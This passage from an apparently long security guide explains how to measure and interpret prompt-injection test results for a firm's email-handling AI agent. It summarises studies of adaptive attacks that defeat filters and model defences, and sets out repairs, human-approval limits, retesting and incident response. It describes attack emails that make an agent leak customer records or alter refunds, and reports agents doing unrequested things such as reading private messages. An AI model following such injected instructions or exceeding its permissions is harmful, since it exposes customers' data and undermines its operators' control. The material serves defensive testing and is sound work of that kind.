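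At the lower limit of the interval, the email leak still ranks just above the compromised component, which has an expected loss of 100,000 euros. A stricter way of calculating the interval puts that limit closer to 0.7 per cent, which would rank the component first, so the test supports the ranking but does not settle it.

The firm can learn even less from smaller groups of attempts. The testers succeeded with one of 60 emails (1.7 per cent) before they saw the system prompt and five of 240 (2.1 per cent) afterwards. The interval for the first group runs from 0.3 to 8.9 per cent, so the firm can't tell whether seeing the prompt helped.

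### If every attempt had failed

Even if none of the 300 emails had worked, the true success rate could still have been about 1 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent, so an agent that leaks in 1 per cent of attempts would pass the test about one time in twenty. When every attempt fails, the rule of three gives almost the same answer by dividing three by the number of attempts.

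If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 40 real attempts is 1 − 0.99^40, or 33 per cent. Management might read "no successful attacks" and not realise that the result is consistent with a one-in-three chance of a leak within a year.

To show with the same confidence that the yearly chance is below 5 per cent, the firm would need far more attempts:

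1. The rate must be low enough for all 40 real attempts to fail with a probability of 95 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.95 gives p = 0.128 per cent.
2. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes 3 ÷ 0.00128, or about 2,340 clean attempts.

At 30 emails a day, that would take 78 working days. The number of clean attempts needed grows with the number of expected attacks, so a firm that expected 400 attacks a year would need about 23,400.

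Public test sets for language models can also miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight such sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in 1,000 would pass every prompt in a 313-prompt set 73 per cent of the time.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that they resemble real attacks. The attempts may not be independent. If the testers had only ten ideas and worded each in 30 ways, and all wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, 300 emails without a successful attack would count as only ten attempts, and the upper limit would be 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The attempts also do not resemble real attacks when attackers learn from their failures.

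### Attackers who adapt

The 2 per cent is an average over the emails the testers happened to write. Suppose one of the six successful emails works in 12 of 20 repeats. An attacker who found it could send only that email and succeed 60 per cent of the time.

The best-known evidence on such attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences of four kinds: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, detectors that screen text, and hidden checks that rely on a secret. Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the others were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work from two kinds of mathematical optimisation, an automated search in which a language model rewrites failed attacks, and a competition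 with more than 500 people.

Most of the defences failed in over 90 per cent of cases, although the failure rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. One defence with a reported failure rate of 2 per cent under fixed attacks failed in 96 per cent of cases. The detector PIGuard failed in 71 per cent. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

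The results apply to determined attackers with plenty of computing power. In the detector tests, the search also received the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the example firm wouldn't see. The study is therefore strong evidence that a low attack success rate in tests with fixed attacks proves little, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed.

### Retests in 2026

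Later work confirms the direction of this result more clearly than its size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the same defences on a small model. The highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. The adaptive rate is nearly double the fixed rate, but still far below 90 per cent. The two studies used different attack methods and models, and a small model may also try to carry out a malicious task and fail.

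The attacker's ability matters as much as the number of tries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had sixteen AI agents share notes while they searched for a text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven target models, resisted the attack in 87 scenarios for the first 150 tries and in 66 for all 320. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 tries, so a tester with only those models would have reported no successful attacks.

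Kurakin and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind, switched off Gemini's defences outside the model. The unrelated tool calls were also mostly harmless, and a model may follow an instruction to make one more readily than an instruction to steal a record. A real product could therefore resist attacks better. In a smaller test on an older Gemini model with those defences on, a similar attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

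Some defences have held in adaptive tests, mostly ones that limit what the software around the model will do:

- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.
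- Progent allows only tool calls on an approved list, which a model can extend. Its developers tried to trick that model with adaptive attacks and report success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an independent retest on an open-weight model, also found that attacks succeeded less often with Progent switched on.
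- *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that no adaptive attacker could authorise an action. The test had 30 scenarios with ten tries each. By the rule of three, no success in 30 scenarios still allows a rate of about 10 per cent, though the developers also rely on a formal proof.

The filter result may not carry over to the example firm. In the test, the filter protected a few planted secrets that should never leave the system, but the firm's agent has to send customers their own data. A filter at the firm would also have to check who receives each record.

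A defence can also work against one kind of attack and fail against another. *CounterSteer* (2026) cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to roughly a quarter of what it was without the defence. It stopped attackers from making an agent call the wrong tool, but some could still change the details of a legitimate call. At the example firm, an attacker might change the amount of a real refund from 60 to 480 euros.

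Sometimes an attack doesn't work as a test of the defence. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an adaptive attack program, but in most set-ups the program never got any signal that would help it improve. The paper does not count those failures as evidence of robustness. Another paper could easily have reported the same runs as an attack success rate of zero.

### Five possible outcomes

Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of a penetration test. In the table, the first, third and fifth examples come from the February test, and the other two are hypothetical.

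| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | An attacker can feasibly make the system violate an objective | Six emails obtain another customer's record |
| Conditional penetration | The attack works only with particular settings or permissions | An email obtains a record only if the agent may open links |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The attacker influences the system without violating an objective | In nine attempts, the agent opens the target's record but doesn't send it |
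| Non-security model failure | The system makes a mistake that no feasible attack caused | The agent gives an ordinary customer the wrong warranty period |
| No observed penetration | The tested attacks didn't violate an objective | All 200 attempts to get a false refund fail |

The first two outcomes differ only slightly. The six leaks also depended on a permission, because the mail tool could write to any address in the test domain. The firm should still call them "confirmed", since the live agent can write to any address too. If the leaks had depended on a setting that only the test copy had, "conditional" would be the accurate label.

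The last outcome, no penetration, is the easiest to exaggerate. Allahbakhsh and colleagues stress that it applies only to the tested scenarios under the stated assumptions and doesn't establish security in general. By the rule of three, the refund attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5 per cent. The testers also sent only single emails, so the results don't cover a fraudster who builds up a false story over a week.

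### Why two success rates can rarely be compared

Suppose another company tests a similar agent and reports an attack success rate of 64 per cent. That agent may be no more vulnerable than the example firm's. If the testers sent 50 different emails per customer and counted a success when any of them worked, a success rate of 2 per cent per email would produce that figure, because 1 − 0.98^50 is about 64 per cent.

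*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published study that compared two ways of getting forbidden answers from a chatbot and reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The rates are not comparable because the first method counted as successful if the best of 392 answers passed, while the second had only one answer. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

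The Gemini 4 Argon result can look alarming or reassuring, depending on whether one counts scenarios or tries. The attackers succeeded in 34 per cent of scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. If they used all 320 in the 66 scenarios where they failed, they made more than 21,000 tries there alone, so fewer than 0.2 per cent of all their tries succeeded.

Tests may also count different things as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about politics that one test set treats as forbidden, and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. A model could be marked as failing on most of these requests for giving acceptable answers.

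Scoring errors can create a difference where none exists. In an example from the same paper, attacks on each of two systems actually succeed half the time, and an automatic judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. But the judge reports success rates of 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second, because it misses more real successes on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. The example firm's testers avoided most of these errors by looking for markers in a mailbox.

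A fair comparison needs the same goals, number of tries, kind of attacker and scoring for both systems. Even then, the intervals may overlap.

### Questions for someone else's report

Suppose a vendor offers the example firm a filter for incoming email, with a report that it stopped all 1,000 attacks in a test. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.3 per cent. Before relying on that figure, the firm should ask:

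- Which version did the testers attack? The filter, the model and the system prompt may all have changed since. If the report gives only a product name, nobody can repeat the test.
- Which permissions did the agent have? An agent without access to customer records can't leak them, with or without a filter.
- How many attempts were there, and how different were they? A thousand attempts could be 50 texts sent 20 times each. The report should also say how many ordinary emails the filter blocked, since a filter that blocks everything stops every attack.
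- Did the attackers adapt? They should have known that the filter was there, seen whether each attempt failed and had time to revise it. If software wrote the attacks, the firm should ask which model it used.
- Who paid for the test, and who decided what to publish? A vendor could commission three tests and publish the best one. A testing company that also sells repairs has the opposite incentive, to make findings sound serious.
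- What did the testers exclude? They may have left out attachments, web pages or the agent's memory. They may also have discarded attempts as invalid or counted an attack only if the agent hid it from the user.

If the vendor answers only some of these questions, the firm can ask for the log of individual attempts so that it can count the distinct texts and apply its own definition of success. Without the log, the firm should treat the 1,000 blocked attacks as a reason to test the filter on its own copy of the system, where its testers already have six attack emails that succeed.

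## Repairing, retesting and preparing for an attack

In all six leaks, the agent opened another customer's record and emailed it to the tester. The example firm could try to make the model ignore such emails, or it could limit the harm when the model follows one. David C of the NCSC recommends limiting the harm, as do the leaders of OWASP's Top 10 project, according to ReversingLabs. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth adds that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, a breach is reduced to a log entry.

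### What to repair first

The most valuable repairs still work after an attacker has fooled the model. That suggests this order:

1. Remove tools and data the agent doesn't need.
2. Limit credentials, so that each account reaches only what the current task requires and expires soon.
3. Restrict outgoing connections, including who can receive mail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits mail, an injected prompt can still send secrets in a plausible email.
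4. Require a person's approval for costly actions.
5. Add filters, and choose a model whose developer has trained it to resist injection.

Ordinary code and settings enforce the first three, whatever the attacker writes. Approval depends on an employee's attention, and filters and training depend on software recognising an attack. But the limits need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

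The list ranks repairs by strength, but the firm needn't make them in that order. It might switch on a filter the same afternoon while its developers spend two weeks rewriting the lookup tool.

### Three changes to the example agent

The firm makes three changes. The staff times below are invented.

| Change | Extra staff work a day | Effect on the 12 paths |
|---|---|---|
| The program looks up one record, using the sender's address, before the model runs | 150 customers writing from unknown addresses, 2 minutes each: 5 hours | Closes three lookup paths and narrows the one from emails |
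| Mail goes only to the address on file | 30 messages meant for someone else, 2 minutes each: 1 hour | Narrows four mail paths |
| An employee approves each refund | 100 refunds, 3 minutes each: 5 hours | Narrows four refund paths |

The total is 11 hours a day, compared with 167 for checking every email.

After the first change, the model has no lookup tool, so text in an attachment, a web page or the supplier's library can't affect which record it receives. A sender could still affect this by forging a customer's address, but the reply would go to the real customer. If no record matches the sender, the agent may answer a general question, since its context contains no customer information. Only employees can change an address on file.

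The database can also cap the program's account at 5,000 records a day. A malicious package on the server would then take 40 days to copy all 200,000 records, which gives the firm time to notice.

Nine paths remain open in a narrower form. An altered warranty document can still mislead the right customer, and a fraudster can still lie about his own order. The developers could close two more paths by replacing the courier's web page with a query whose code accepts only a delivery date.

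The testers then repeat the 300 attempts on a copy with the new limits, knowing what has changed and starting from the six emails that worked. None of the attempts obtains a record, though no successes in 300 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of about 1 per cent. The tool log shows that in 11 attempts the model tried to write to the tester's mailbox, and the mail tool blocked it each time. The model therefore still follows some attack emails, but the repair does not depend on the model resisting them. The testers also resend the 20 ordinary complaints to check that the agent can still do its job.

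### Separating instructions from outside content

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further and stops outside text from adding any action to the agent's plan. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
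2. A quarantined model reads the outside content and extracts what the program needs, such as an order number. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and the privileged model never sees values from outside.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's policy and allows or refuses the call.

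If an employee asks such an assistant to email the supplier a list of this week's kettle faults, a malicious complaint could put a false entry in the list, but it couldn't add a second email to the plan.

CaMeL suits the example agent poorly because it trusts the user's request, and the firm receives requests from strangers. The developers would have to give the privileged model one fixed request, such as "answer the complaint under the firm's rules". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests simpler designs for a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot can match each message to a list of permitted requests, or drop the customer's message from the context before the model writes the reply. The list would block reasonable requests that the developers hadn't foreseen.

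CaMeL makes agents fail some tasks in which the next step depends on what they read. If a receipt shows that the kettle came from another shop, an ordinary agent can change course, but a CaMeL agent can only do so if its plan already contains that branch. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarised the original CaMeL results as comparable task performance with nearly all attacks stopped, so the drop in performance seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the model.

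The security results are better. On a separate set of tasks, where several agents pass work to one another, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 12.9 per cent without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. The remaining attacks worked because one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another agent, which trusted those instructions. An extended version of CaMeL sends such text through a separate channel, and none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against it. However, the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and one of the researchers also helped develop CaMeL.

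In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a screen. These agents have to prepare for many more situations. Their version kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still influence which planned branch the agent took, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before any step runs. The example firm could use it to reject every plan that pays a refund without first checking the order, although the method may also reject some safe plans.

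### What filters add

If a filter blocks text that looks like an injection, an attacker has to get past the filter as well as manipulate the model, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stress that filtering doesn't guarantee protection.

Filters, like most other defences, do worse when attackers adapt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent using the old GPT-4o-mini model, but 28 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded. Across the defences they tested, attacks worked best when the user left the agent to take its actions from the content it read. The example firm does roughly this when it tells its agent to deal with customers' emails.

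Filters also don't reliably catch successful attacks. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), two production detectors missed 53 to 68 per cent of them, and the attacks they missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

False alarms vary even more. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2 per cent of harmless emails, but 30.1 per cent of harmless tool outputs in a test of agents. It would have stopped 69.1 per cent of the tasks in that test, while another detector, Horizon-Labs, would have stopped none. In a test on long documents in *LongPIBench* (2026), some detectors flagged every harmless document and others missed every attack. A filter that works on short emails may therefore be useless on the supplier's manuals.

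At a false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent, the example firm would get 60 false alarms a day, which would take two hours to check. That is a reasonable amount of work for a filter on incoming mail, since the filter stops crude attacks and shows the firm which attacks people are trying. The firm should measure the false alarm rate on its own emails and tool outputs before it lets a filter block anything.

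### Whether human approval is enough

The evidence indicates that human approval does not make other safeguards unnecessary, at least where approval requests are frequent, although many people believe it does.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands. But according to the website Hyrax, Anthropic also tested people with dangerous commands and found that they stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The company used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent repeat of the test would be welcome.

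Independent studies found that people were more careful, but still unreliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried seven things nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of these. Another group could set rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only about 40 per cent. The whole session had only 18 actions, and no attacker was trying to disguise them.

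The information in the prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers requests that could look harmless to someone who didn't know what the agent had done earlier, such as a request to send an approved recipient a file made from forbidden data. People approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 24 per cent with a display that quoted the user's original instruction and explained how the agent had made the file, and 32.5 per cent with a plain list of the same events. The study was too small to establish that the explanatory display worked better than the list. People also took twice as long with that display as with the ordinary prompt.

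Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. It recommends showing users whether an action can be undone.

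One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that users read the plans, though many of the rejected plans may have been bad.

Reviewing a hundred refunds a day is enough to make approval a habit. If the firm used an ordinary prompt and its staff did no better than those volunteers, more than half of the false refunds would still go through. The refund tool's code should therefore first reject any refund that has no matching order or exceeds the price paid. For the rest, the employee should see the order and earlier refunds directly from the firm's database, not in the agent's summary. The head of customer service can add a few false requests to the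 queue each week and count how many her staff approve.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs he fears that security staff will respond to OWASP's advice by adding more approval steps. He would rather see systems that detect failures quickly and correct them. Quick detection would also help the example firm, but it can't bring back a record that has already left its systems.

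### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was when it was tested. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the same attacks on undefended agents succeeded in 0 per cent of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 36.1 per cent with GPT-4.1, so changing the model can greatly change the result. Kovrr, a company that estimates cyber risk, notes that the provider may change the model after the customer has checked the system.

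| Trigger | What the example firm tests again |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full set of email and refund attempts |
| New tool | Attacks from every outside source that try to use the tool |
| New data source | Attacks from that source on every action |
| New supplier or host | What the supplier can reach, and attacks through anything it sends |
| Relevant incident elsewhere | The reported method, adapted to the firm's agent |

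Smaller changes, such as a new system prompt, need only a short automated test with the six known emails and a few forbidden tool calls. The firm should also set a date for the next full test, perhaps a year away, because attackers' methods improve even if nothing at the firm changes.

### The first hours after a suspected attack

Suppose an employee notices that the live agent has sent a customer's order history to a stranger. The firm should take these steps:

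1. Stop the agent's actions. Staff switch off the mail and refund tools and let new emails wait. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping continuing harm first, with measures that staff can reverse. AI Investigations, a practitioners' checklist, recommends suspending the program instead of ending it, since ending it could destroy evidence.
2. Revoke its credentials at the services that accept them, such as the payment service and the database. Deleting a key from the agent's server leaves any stolen copy working. If staff suspect a worm like Miasma, they should disconnect the server first.
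3. Preserve the prompts, the model's outputs and the tool logs, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. AI Investigations advises against asking the agent why it acted, because the answer would contaminate the record.
4. Check the memory and stored documents. Staff copy any suspicious note or document as evidence, then remove it. Otherwise the attack may resume when they switch the agent back on.
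5. Notify those affected, including customers, the payment service and any supplier whose content carried the attack. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the firm normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to tell the authority.

Ordinary incident plans cover some of this, but the Cloud Security Alliance points out that they assume predictable behaviour, flaws that somebody can patch, and evidence in system logs and disk images. An injection may leave nothing to patch and no intruder to remove, and it may be hard to reproduce. If a malicious email works one time in fifty, investigators would have to test it about 150 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work again.

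The plan therefore has to ensure that the right records exist before an attack. The industry coalition CoSAI recommends logging prompts, model activity, tool executions and changes to memory, according to the security firm RockCyber. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) also includes sample playbooks for prompt injection, false memories and poisoned documents. Akto, which sells security for AI agents, advises investigators to examine every system the agent could reach, not just the one where the problem first appeared.

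If the attack had gone on for three weeks, the agent would have handled 105,000 emails. With complete tool logs, the firm could find every message that sent a record to an address other than the one on file and warn only the customers affected, rather than possibly having to warn all 200,000. To practise its response, the firm can restore the old permissions on the test copy, send it one of the six emails, and time how long staff take to revoke the credentials and find the leaked record.
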